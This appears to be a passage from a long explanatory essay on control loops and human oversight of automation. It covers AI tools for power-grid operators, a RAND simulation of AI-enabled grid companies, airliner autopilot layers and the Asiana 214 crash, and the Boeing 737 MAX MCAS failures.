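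The harder problem is proving stability. The calculations in the first section depend on the gain, which is how strongly the controller responds to an error, and a governor's gain is the same at every frequency. Suppose a neural network imitates the governor to within 5 MW. Its output could still jump by 10 MW between two frequencies only 0.001 Hz apart, a local gain of about 10,000 MW per hertz, or fifty times the governor's. This would cause at worst some jitter if the 5 MW bound held for every reading, but a test establishes the bound only for the readings the engineers tried. Engineers can also build a network whose gain never exceeds a chosen value, which makes a proof possible again, but such a network offers little benefit in a governor that measures one number and moves one valve.

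Machine learning is more useful where a fixed rule fails. A broken power line lying on dry ground may draw less current than ordinary customers, so a relay with a simple current threshold can miss it. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, by PSRC, a committee of the engineering association IEEE, lists neural-network detection of such faults among emerging applications. It also lists early detection of slow voltage instability, which could give an operator time to act.

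Data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, AZoM reports, and PNNL's Todd Hay argues that people can't keep up and need automated tools, including AI that helps them make informed decisions. This speed is a reason to automate the response, but not to give operators AI advice during the change. An operator who needs 60 seconds to respond is about 2,000 times too slow for a change that takes 0.03 seconds, even with better advice. AI could help earlier by finding out which sudden changes the grid couldn't absorb, so that operators can buy reserve or limit how abruptly a data centre may change its demand.

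### RAND's simulation of a grid with more and more AI

In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025), Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues at RAND adapted an existing game to test what happens as AI spreads among the companies on a grid. The players are generators, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much to supply to consumers. In the paper, "operators" means these companies, not control-room staff.

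Each player earns a payoff from its own costs or benefits, minus a large penalty for any mismatch between total production and consumption. At each step, the simulation cuts some players off from the communication network and picks one player at random. If that player is still connected, it changes its output. The chance that it selects an action with payoff u is proportional to exp(T u), where T is a constant. A larger T makes the best action more likely, but bad actions always have a small probability.

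Tapia and colleagues gave some players one of four advantages and called them AI-enabled. The first let them choose among all possible actions, while the other players could choose only actions close to their current one. The others were more frequent turns, half the risk of disconnection, and a larger T. For each advantage, the researchers varied the number of AI-enabled players, mostly from 1 to 12 of each kind, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps per setting. They scored each run by the players' total welfare, for which the best value is near zero.

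Only the wider choice of actions made some runs unstable. With a few AI-enabled players, welfare rose to about -15,000 and stayed there. With more, it rose faster, but a growing number of runs fell towards a much worse state, around -4.5 million. In the paper's replication of the original game, where every player could choose any action, no run that reached this state recovered. The paper is inconsistent about the threshold, listing six adopters of each kind as both stable and unstable.

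An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 steps. If a generator at 300 MW can move only 10 MW at a time, its worst choice is a small error that the next player can offset. A generator that can jump straight to zero can create a 300 MW gap, and the next player may be of the wrong kind, or too constrained, to fill it. When the researchers limited AI-enabled players to nearby actions as well, the runs settled at about -970,000. This avoided the worst state but was far below what a few unrestricted players achieved.

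More frequent turns did little harm in the model, but this result doesn't show that fast AI is safe as long as its actions are small. Only one player moves at a time and none acts on delayed information, so the oscillations described in the first section cannot arise. The model also leaves out overloaded lines, cascading failures, and a central dispatcher who could correct several players at once. It represents AI as a longer list of options, with no learning. The paper is a working paper without formal peer review, and its replication did not fully match the published original. According to RAND's popular account, companies without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but this goes beyond the paper, in which those companies only had fewer actions to choose from.

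### What regulators and grid companies have decided

By August 2026, no US state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). Arizona had opened the only formal inquiry. In September, Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York was auditing its utilities' AI use and that regulators saw new risks to critical infrastructure.

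Mandatory national reliability standards already apply to AI indirectly, because any system with access to the computers that run the high-voltage grid has to meet rules on access, software changes and vulnerability checks. Mondaq notes that compliance may be difficult for a model that its developer updates often. Mondaq also leaves open whether a company would face the same penalties for an AI-driven decision that breaks a standard as for a human one.

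Grid companies are cautious about AI. ERCOT considers language models promising as supporting tools if experts oversee them. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight." RAND proposes that power companies be required to report any use of AI and that regulators set up test environments for it.

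Auditing is a practical obstacle. Wilden quotes an expert who thinks that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. A company can mostly recover the first two by storing the input data, the model version and the output. The reason for the output is harder to recover. ERCOT describes methods that estimate how much each input contributed, and others that show what change in the inputs would have altered the result. An investigator could check an explanation such as "the tool would have ranked line B first if its flow had been 20 MW higher". Auditing a governor requires only the frequency record and the droop setting.

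### Choosing from a list that software wrote

Operators already choose from lists of reserve offers that software sorts by price. It is easy to see whether the cheapest offer is at the top, but a list ranked by risk and operator preferences is much harder to check by eye, and an operator can't see the options that the software left out. In the example of power flowing from A to C, a switching tool would recommend opening the breaker between A and B. It might leave out the option of reducing output at a power station near A and increasing it at one near C, which would clear the overload without leaving C dependent on a single line.

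An operator choosing from an AI tool's list of options keeps real authority if they have time to test an option independently and a workable alternative to the whole list. If they have 10 minutes and each of three options takes two minutes to simulate, they can test all three and still have four minutes to consider an alternative. If they have only two minutes, they can test one option, probably the top one, and then only accept or reject it.

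Siemens Energy's project aims for recommendations that operators will accept. A high acceptance rate could mean that the advice is good or that operators have stopped checking it. Researchers could distinguish the two in a simulator by planting errors in some recommendations. If operators approved 19 of 20 sound recommendations and 15 of 20 faulty ones, they would be catching only a quarter of the errors.

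## How pilots command an airliner's automation

A grid operator instructs the fast control loops from above and seldom takes over from one. An airline pilot can step in at almost every layer, by typing a route into a computer, turning a dial or flying by hand, and may do all three within ten minutes. Each choice changes which loops keep running underneath.

### From the control surfaces to the timetable

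| Layer | What it controls | Rough response time | Where its instructions come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | position of each control surface | under 0.1 seconds | rate damping |
| Rate damping | how fast the aircraft rolls or pitches | under 1 second | attitude hold, or the pilot's hands |
| Attitude hold | bank and pitch angles | 1 to 3 seconds | flight-path guidance |
| Flight-path guidance | heading, altitude and speed | 10 to 30 seconds | the pilots' dials or the flight management computer |
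| Flight management | the route, with altitudes and speeds along it | minutes | the pilots, who load the flight plan |
| Flight plan | route, fuel and cruising altitude | hours | the airline's dispatcher and the captain |
| Schedule | which aircraft flies where | weeks to months | the airline's planners |

These times are order-of-magnitude estimates of how quickly a large airliner responds. The computers recalculate much more often. *Guidance, Navigation & Control (GNC)*, an anonymous engineering reference, gives 200 to 1,000 calculations per second for the innermost loop of a typical autopilot or missile, 5 to 50 for guidance, and one or fewer for the planner at the top.

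Suppose an aircraft has drifted to the right of its route. Moving the ailerons, the hinged panels near the wingtips, makes it roll. The roll builds up a bank angle, the bank gradually changes the heading, and the new heading carries the aircraft sideways. If the ailerons stayed deflected until the aircraft was back on its route, it would roll far past any safe bank angle.

Designers avoid this with successive loop closure, which applies the cascade from the first section several times. They start with a loop that controls the roll rate. A second loop measures the bank angle and sets the target roll rate, a third measures the heading and sets the target bank angle, and a fourth measures the distance from the route and sets the target heading. At each step they treat the inner loop as perfect, assuming that the aircraft banks at 20 degrees as soon as that is the target. This is a fair approximation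 only for changes slower than the inner loop's bandwidth. Beard and McLain (2012), in *Small Unmanned Aircraft*, therefore typically separate the loops by Skogestad's factor of ten or more. *Successive loop closure*, a set of notes on the same method, recommends choosing the gain so that the largest expected error just moves the control to its limit. If the ailerons can move 20 degrees and the largest expected bank error is 40 degrees, the gain is 0.5.

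Part of the difference in speed between the control loops comes from physics. At 210 knots and 25 degrees of bank, an aircraft turns at about 2.4 degrees per second, so a 30-degree change of heading takes at least 12 seconds, while the bank itself settles in two or three. Improving an inner loop can also help the loops outside it. Hansen's patent, *Method and apparatus for an aircraft inner loop control system*, claims that a better inner loop for pitch allows higher gains in the outer loops.

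### A vehicle too quick for its own layers

In *Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Control of a Generic Hypersonic Vehicle*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Müller (2026) applied the same layering to a simulated vehicle that can fly at up to 24 times the speed of sound. Slower loops controlled attitude and position, and faster ones controlled rotation rates and speed. Good aerodynamic models are scarce at such speeds, so the fast loops relied mostly on sensors, using the aircraft's measured motion to calculate how much further to move each control. This method works well as long as the measurements are up to date.

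With no measurement delay, the controller followed its targets accurately. When Müller delayed all the measurements equally, the up-and-down motion stayed stable until the delay reached the full margin the design allowed, but the sideways and rolling motion became unstable at about half of it. He attributes the difference to the vehicle's slender shape, which gives its sideways and rolling motion very short natural time constants. The slower loops assume that the vehicle's attitude barely changes while the rate loop settles, but here it changes too soon. When different sensors had different delays, control of both kinds of motion deteriorated rapidly.

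The factor of two comes from one simulated vehicle, so it may not carry over to others. But the limit depends on the vehicle as well as the controller's settings, so making the outer loop gentler removes only part of the problem.

### Setpoints, limits and modes on one approach

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, was descending towards San Francisco in clear weather. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reconstructs the approach from the accident report. The glideslope, a radio beam that marks a descent path of about 3 degrees, was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent themselves. The pilot flying was a trainee captain with 9,684 flight hours but few in a 777. An instructor on his first flight in that role monitored him, and a relief first officer observed from a seat behind.

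The crew gave the autopilot setpoints by turning dials on a panel. They selected a heading, then altitudes of 3,100 and 1,800 feet, a speed of 180 knots, and descent rates of 1,000, 1,500 and again 1,000 feet per minute. Anyone in the cockpit could compare a dial with the matching instrument, but choosing the right number was harder. At 180 knots an aircraft covers three nautical miles a minute, so it must descend at about 950 feet per minute to follow a 3-degree path. The aircraft was already too high, and the selected 1,000 left only about 50 feet per minute for losing the excess height.

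Limits apply without anyone selecting them. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. On an Airbus A320, which the trainee had flown before, the flight computers normally block any command that would exceed a safe angle, and they stop a turn at 67 degrees of bank however far the pilot pushes the stick. The 777's computers instead make the controls heavier, and a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed the limit. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint group of regulators, industry and researchers sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cites the A320 that landed on the Hudson River in 2009, where accident investigators found that the limit on the wing's angle had helped. A limit can also act on a false reading, as an automatic nose-down function called MCAS did in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

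Modes exist because a pilot has two main controls for speed and descent, engine thrust and the elevator on the tail, which raises or lowers the nose. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot adjusts the nose to hold the descent rate, and the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, can hold the speed. In flight level change mode, the autopilot adjusts the nose to hold the speed, while thrust stays high for a climb or low for a descent. In a third mode, HOLD, the autothrottle leaves the levers where they are.

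| Pilot's input during a descent | Vertical speed mode, autothrottle holding speed | Flight level change mode | Autopilot off, autothrottle in HOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select a lower speed | thrust falls, descent rate stays the same | nose rises, descent slows | nothing moves |
| Select 3,000 feet while lower than that | descent continues | thrust rises, aircraft climbs | nothing moves |

The crew of Flight 214 encountered four of these six results in about seven minutes. A wrong setpoint is at least visible as a wrong number, but the wrong mode can make the aircraft do something nobody intended while every number on the panel is correct.

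### Asiana 214: a speed setting with nothing behind it

The aircraft was descending in flight level change mode when air traffic control told the crew to slow to 180 knots and hold that speed until 5 nautical miles from the airport. When the trainee turned the speed dial down from 210 knots, the autopilot raised the nose to slow the aircraft, and the descent rate fell to 300 feet per minute. He switched to vertical speed mode and increased the descent rate, but reduced it too early. At the final approach fix, 5.4 nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was 450 feet too high. The crew set the altitude dial to 3,000 feet, the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. This had no effect in vertical speed mode.

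The trainee then selected flight level change mode again, expecting it to cut the thrust and steepen the descent. Instead, the nose rose and the thrust levers moved forward. Two of the investigators told AeroSafety World that he had apparently forgotten the target altitude of 3,000 feet he had set less than a minute earlier. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into HOLD, and from then on it did not control the speed.

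Roger Cox, one of the investigators, explains that Boeing designed HOLD to let pilots adjust the thrust briefly by moving the levers, without having to disengage the autothrottle as they did on older models. But the trainee believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would return to the selected speed. He also counted on a feature that activates the autothrottle when the speed gets too low. That feature was unavailable in HOLD, so a single mode change had removed both the speed control and the low-speed protection.

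The crew could have restored automatic speed control without meaning to. Each pilot has a switch for the flight director, which displays steering cues. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots if both switches had been off at the same moment. Asiana's informal practice was to turn both off and then one back on, but this crew turned one back on before the other was off.

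| Height | Airspeed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 feet | 165 knots | the trainee selects 137 knots |
| 500 feet | 137 knots | engines still at idle |
| 219 feet | about 130 knots | the path lights beside the runway all show red, meaning far too low |
| 90 feet | about 110 knots | the instructor says "speed" and pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 39 feet | 103 knots | the control column shakes to warn of a stall |

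About three seconds later, the landing gear and rear fuselage struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died.

Until 500 feet, the crew wanted the speed to fall. The thrust levers failed to move when the speed reached 137 knots, and no instrument changed to signal this. The display had highlighted the change to HOLD for 10 seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. The instructor was busy with the flaps when the trainee selected the mode, and the trainee did not announce it. The instructor then did not notice the low airspeed for about 17 seconds, and the trainee did not notice it for at least 24.

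The heights and descent rates imply that the aircraft lost a little under half a knot per second between 500 and 219 feet. Below 219 feet it lost roughly 2 knots per second, because the trainee responded to the red lights by raising the nose. This would have been correct if the autothrottle had been adding thrust, and Informa Markets notes that it would have worked on the Airbus. At 219 feet the aircraft was less than 15 seconds from the water. The pilots had unknowingly taken the place of a control loop that corrects speed in seconds, and they needed longer than that to notice that anything was wrong.

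The low-speed warning also came late, at 120 knots, a threshold intended for cruise, when an aircraft has height to spare. Engines need several seconds to build up thrust from idle, so the investigators recommended an approach alert that takes height and engine response into account.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's mishandling of the descent, poor monitoring and late decision to abandon the landing. It listed the automation's complexity and poor documentation as contributing factors. Asiana argued that the crew had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough. KQED reports that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem, and that the airline wanted an audible warning whenever the autothrottle stops maintaining speed. The two positions are compatible. The crew had several cues they should have acted on, and one of Asiana's own instructors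 had warned the trainee's class that the autothrottle could stop maintaining speed, which he called an anomaly. But a design in which moving a lever can have this effect relies on the pilot to remember it at the busiest moment of the flight.

A different design would make the protection independent of the mode. *Development and Flight Testing of an Automatic Flight Control System* (Karlsson, 2024) describes a controller that coordinates pitch and thrust. Near the edge of the safe speed range, it prioritizes speed over the vertical path when it allocates the available energy. Karlsson's institute tested it on a light twin-engine aircraft in 2016. Close to the ground, the engines would also have to deliver enough thrust in time, since an aircraft at 200 feet can't descend to gain speed.

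### How common mode errors are

The FAA-sponsored group found mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents it reviewed. In more than half of all the accidents reviewed, investigators had described the pilots as out of the control loop, meaning unprepared to take over when necessary, and in about a quarter the pilots had been overconfident in the automation. These are shares of accidents, so they don't give the risk per flight. The group also warns that investigation agencies differ in what they cover, which affects any such count.

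Crews also have trouble with modes on ordinary flights. Observers who rode along rated how well crews used the automation, and mode handling contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings. Crews could follow every rule about checking and announcing modes and still end up confused. Those who avoided confusion worked out in advance what a mode would do and discussed it more than the procedures required.

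The automation makes some mode changes itself. An aircraft following a programmed descent path may switch to holding its speed because it can't do both, and airlines told the group that such changes were common. A mode can also stay engaged for too long. The group cites a regional jet that crashed in Missouri in 2004 after climbing in vertical speed mode, which holds the climb rate and lets the speed fall if the engines can't sustain both. The jet reached 41,000 feet with critically little energy.

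Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, resembles Asiana 214 more closely. A faulty height sensor caused the autothrottle to reduce thrust as if for touchdown. The autopilot raised the nose to keep the aircraft on its path, and the aircraft slowed. Dekker (2009), in a human factors report for the Dutch Safety Board, calls this an automation surprise and discusses how hard it is for a crew to notice a "non-event."

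Remedies have been partial. Some airlines have pilots call out every mode change, but others find this burdensome and distracting. Several airlines told the FAA's group that they had emphasised modes so much that pilots paid too little attention to the flight path itself. The group recommended better training in the short term, and fewer and simpler modes in the long term. In a 2012 study that the Asiana investigators cited, 60% of pilots said they did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown passengers for about three months.

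Later FAA advisory work extended the concern to software that calculates and presents information, a category that would include a tool that ranks options for a grid operator. ACT ARC's *Recommendation 19-3* warns that the complexity of this software makes it harder for pilots to notice when information is late, degraded or incomplete, and that the software may erode their skills and engagement.

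### Bainbridge's ironies and the evidence on manual skill

At the hearing on Asiana 214, the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that designers compensating for unreliable people had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types," as WGBH's *NTSB* (2014) reports. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had made a similar argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial process control.

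Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People monitor poorly because they can't attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. They lose the skill to take over if they don't practice, and taking over demands more skill than usual because conditions are abnormal. A good automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the controller has no control authority left. When a computer decides faster than a person can, or weighs more factors, the person can check only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also argued that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

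Asiana 214 fits this description well. The airline's policy encouraged full use of the automation, and according to *Operational Factors*, slides from an NTSB board meeting, its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The trainee had never flown a real 777 on a visual approach without a glideslope. He also did not trim the aircraft, that is, adjust the tail so that the column needs no steady force. He was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force at the normal approach speed, so the few extra pounds as the speed dropped were easy to miss.

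Pilots can lack a skill for years without anyone noticing, if they are lucky. In the observers' data, crews landed safely in 97% of approaches that did not meet the criteria for a stable approach. They abandoned the other 3%, and in 98% of those go-arounds the aircraft exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for its flap setting. A crew on an unstable approach therefore chooses between a landing that nearly always works and a manoeuvre that it rarely practises and usually performs imperfectly.

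There is less general evidence that automation erodes flying skill. Almost every group the FAA's working group interviewed mentioned a possible decline, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines don't usually collect data on manual flying. A 1995 study by Veillette and colleagues found significant differences in manual control between pilots of more and less automated aircraft, especially in abnormal situations, but the two groups may have differed for other reasons. The working group still considered the possible decline critically important, partly because future routes will require so much precision that pilots may not be allowed to fly them by hand.

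The same group found that pilots often prevent accidents. Equipment malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of normal flights and in more than half of the major incidents reviewed, which by definition ended without an accident. Some malfunctions had no checklist because the designers had not anticipated them.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Long flights carry extra pilots so that some can rest. Flight 214, which lasted 10 hours and 24 minutes, had four. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Single-pilot operations would go further and have one pilot fly the whole flight alone.

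The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, to study single-pilot and extended minimum-crew flights. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that, for single-pilot flights, safety equivalent to that of a two-pilot crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, quotes the same finding for extended minimum-crew flights. The finding leaves open whether a different cockpit could provide equivalent safety. According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the study found that today's technology could not adequately reduce the risks from incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking.

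The case for a single pilot is strongest in cruise, because height gives a resting colleague time to return. But waking up also takes time. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, studied the grogginess that follows sleep as part of the same project. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, two pilots were at the controls when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. The captain returned from his rest about a minute and a half later, and the aircraft hit the water less than three minutes after that.

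Asiana 214 provides evidence both for and against cross-checking. Three pilots missed the same mode change and falling speed, so having more people watch doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a problem when they all share a wrong expectation. But the observer called out the excessive descent rate three times, and the pilots slowly reduced it.

IFALPA argues that automation can add safety to a two-pilot crew but can't replace either pilot. The pilots it represents have jobs at stake, but the regulator's study reaches the same conclusion for current aircraft. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that before EASA reconsiders, cockpits will need systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and alertness, detect security threats and provide autonomous backups. A system that assesses whether the pilot is fit to fly would also need a rule for what to do when it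 finds the pilot unfit. If it wrongly locked out a sleepy pilot, there would be no second pilot to object.

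## The Boeing 737 MAX and the limits of human correction

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people on the two aircraft died. Both crews spent their last minutes trying to raise the nose while an automatic function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), kept pushing it down. Boeing had assessed the safety of MCAS on the assumption that pilots would recognise a fault and correct it within seconds.

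### What MCAS did, and why it could act again

An airliner's horizontal tail has two moving parts. Pilots move the elevator, the hinged rear edge, with the control column. The larger surface in front of it, the stabiliser, tilts slowly as a whole. Pilots trim the 737 by tilting the stabiliser until they no longer have to keep a steady force on the column. They do this with electric switches on the column or by turning a wheel by hand.

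The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to raise the nose further when the wing was already meeting the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing responded with changes to the aerodynamics and with MCAS, which tilted the stabiliser nose-down in those conditions. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted. It read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. Once the reading fell below a threshold, MCAS returned the stabiliser to its original position.

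Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their trim switches. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again. This made sense if the reading was correct, because the nose was still too high, but with a sensor stuck at a high value the cycle could repeat indefinitely. A single activation could tilt the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, but each use of the trim switches allowed another activation. In a bulletin quoted in SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, Boeing warned that the stabiliser could reach its nose-down limit unless the pilots countered the inputs completely and switched off the electric trim.

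On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS tilted the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in 9 seconds, or 0.28 degrees per second. The captain's longest trim input moved it back 1.9 degrees, also in 9 seconds, or 0.21 degrees per second. At these rates, a pilot needs 12 seconds of continuous trimming to undo one full activation, and the next begins 5 seconds after the trimming stops. A pilot who trims for only 6 seconds each time leaves the stabiliser about 1.2 degrees further nose-down after every cycle.

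### How its authority grew

The first version of MCAS could tilt the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019). It was meant for fairly high speeds, but Boeing later extended it to low speeds, and in March 2016 decided to revise it to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. The force on a tail surface grows with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the stabiliser has to tilt four times as far for the same effect, which is about how much Boeing raised the limit, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

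The first version of MCAS had also required an unusually high g-force, so a false angle reading alone could not trigger it. Boeing dropped that condition when it extended MCAS to normal low-speed flight. MCAS could now move the tail four times as far, based on a single sensor.

This also made the pilots' reaction time matter much more. At 0.28 degrees per second, the first version would have reached its limit in about two seconds, before most pilots could have responded. The revised version could keep moving the stabiliser for nine. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming a response within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. In three seconds MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.8 degrees, which takes about four seconds of trimming to undo. Even a pilot who always responded within three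 seconds would have had to repeat the correction about every 12 seconds until somebody switched off the electric trim.

### What the safety assessment tested

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, one that should be rare and could reduce the crew's control or increase their workload. The two higher ratings are "hazardous" and "catastrophic". US rules prohibit designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a trigger that relied on one sensor.

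The rating rested on several assumptions about pilots, which Boeing said it used for all its models. Boeing assumed that the crew would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would trim immediately to relieve any heavy force on the column, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. The FAA supported the assumption about trimming in its guidance to manufacturers, which said that because pilots would act at once, such forces "are not considered to exist for any significant duration."

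Boeing checked the rating with pilots in an engineering simulator, by moving the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The false reading that triggers MCAS also sets off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. The accident crews therefore had to diagnose several apparently unrelated problems, while the simulator pilots had only one.

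Accounts conflict on how much movement Boeing simulated. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests covered movement to MCAS's maximum authority, and that pilots repeated the assessment after the 2016 revision without changing the rating. According to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed, or repeated activations. The repeated activations matter more, because their cumulative movement eventually overwhelmed the crews.

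The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that a fault could produce, on the MAX and other airliners. A joint FAA and industry study had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but that manufacturers did not commonly use them and regulators did not require them.

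### Three crews and the same fault

Three crews faced this fault, and one landed safely. That crew flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before its accident, with the same false reading, about 20 degrees too high on the left side. They countered several automatic movements before the captain noticed the pattern and flipped the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched the motor off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light.

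The next crew countered the first two movements and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from acting. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes, or on average at least once every 18 seconds. The crew trimmed nose-up each time, but did not fully counter the last few movements. They had no way of knowing that MCAS was causing the movements, because Boeing's training for pilots moving to the MAX did not cover it.

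The Ethiopian crew had more information, since Boeing and the FAA had sent out instructions after the first accident. Just after take-off, the left sensor jumped to a reading 59 degrees above the right one. The table combines figures from SKYbrary and from *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, published by the French accident investigation agency (BEA). One unit is one degree of stabiliser angle, and lower numbers are further nose-down.

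| Event on the Ethiopian flight | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Take-off | 5.6 units |
| Autopilot engaged for 33 seconds | 4.6 |
| First MCAS activation, 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| Second MCAS activation | 0.4 |
| Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds, crew uses the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| About two and a half minutes with the electric motor off | 2.1 |
| Two brief trim inputs, with the motor apparently on again | 2.3 |
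| Last MCAS activation, 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The captain undid the second activation but had hardly corrected the first. When the crew used the cutout switches, the stabiliser was still more than two units below where it had been before MCAS acted, and he was pulling on the column with about 80 pounds of force. The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, which pilots of earlier 737s could keep when they switched off the automatic trim. The crew could then trim only with the hand wheel, which the Ethiopian investigators judged would have taken too much force and time.

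The engines were still at take-off thrust, partly because the false reading also affected the automatic thrust control. The speed rose past its target of 238 knots to more than 360, which more than doubled the force that a given tail angle produces. After two and a half minutes, the crew apparently restored the electric trim and used it twice, very briefly. Five seconds later, MCAS acted again. Over 3.5 seconds, starting in the last second of that movement, the crew's pull weakened from 100 to 78 pounds and the aircraft went from slightly nose-up to almost 8 degrees nose-down. The recorders stopped 23 seconds after that MCAS activation began.

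### Limiting authority instead of assuming a response

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS in three ways. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and it can't tilt the stabiliser further than the crew can counter by pulling on the column. Pilots must also train for MCAS failures in a simulator.

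The sensor comparison alone would have prevented all three events, since the two sensors' readings differed by 20 degrees or more. It doesn't help if both sensors give the same false reading, such as when both have frozen. With only two sensors, the computer can't tell which one is wrong when they disagree, so MCAS has to switch off. That is acceptable because the aircraft can be flown without it. The limit of one activation would have given the Ethiopian captain time. He was already pulling with at least 90 pounds of force after the first activation, but 12 seconds of trimming would have permanently reversed its effect. The limit on authority protects against faults that the other two changes miss.

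That limit applies the principle that an inner loop is safe only if the outer loop can overpower it with time to spare. In the water tank, the worst rise was the fill rate multiplied by the operator's response time. A cap on total movement also bounds the displacement. Let A be that cap and C the largest displacement a person can counter. If A is well below C, the person can counter the displacement however late they respond. Otherwise, safety depends on the response time, which designers have to estimate for tired, startled or confused people. The original MCAS could activate repeatedly, so A was in effect the stabiliser's whole nose-down range.

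C can also shrink while the fault continues. The Ethiopian crew could counter less as the aircraft sped up and they grew tired, so designers have to compare A with the lowest value C reaches during the fault. An off switch that also disables the operator's own controls reduces C when the operator needs it most.

Limiting the inner loop's authority also limits how much it can correct. Boeing increased MCAS's authority because 0.6 degrees was too little at low speed. Some protective functions have to be stronger than the operator. For example, the relays that shed load on a power grid act before anyone could object. The safety of such functions has to come from reliable measurements and a narrow set of permitted actions. The original MCAS lacked reliable measurements, and its actions were narrowly limited only within a single activation.

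### How much the crew's performance counted

In their final report on the Ethiopian accident, published in December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the only probable cause. Most of the ten contributing factors they listed concern Boeing's design, assessment or training. US and French investigators agreed that MCAS had contributed, but objected that the report included too little about the crew. The Ethiopian investigators did not include the American comments, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

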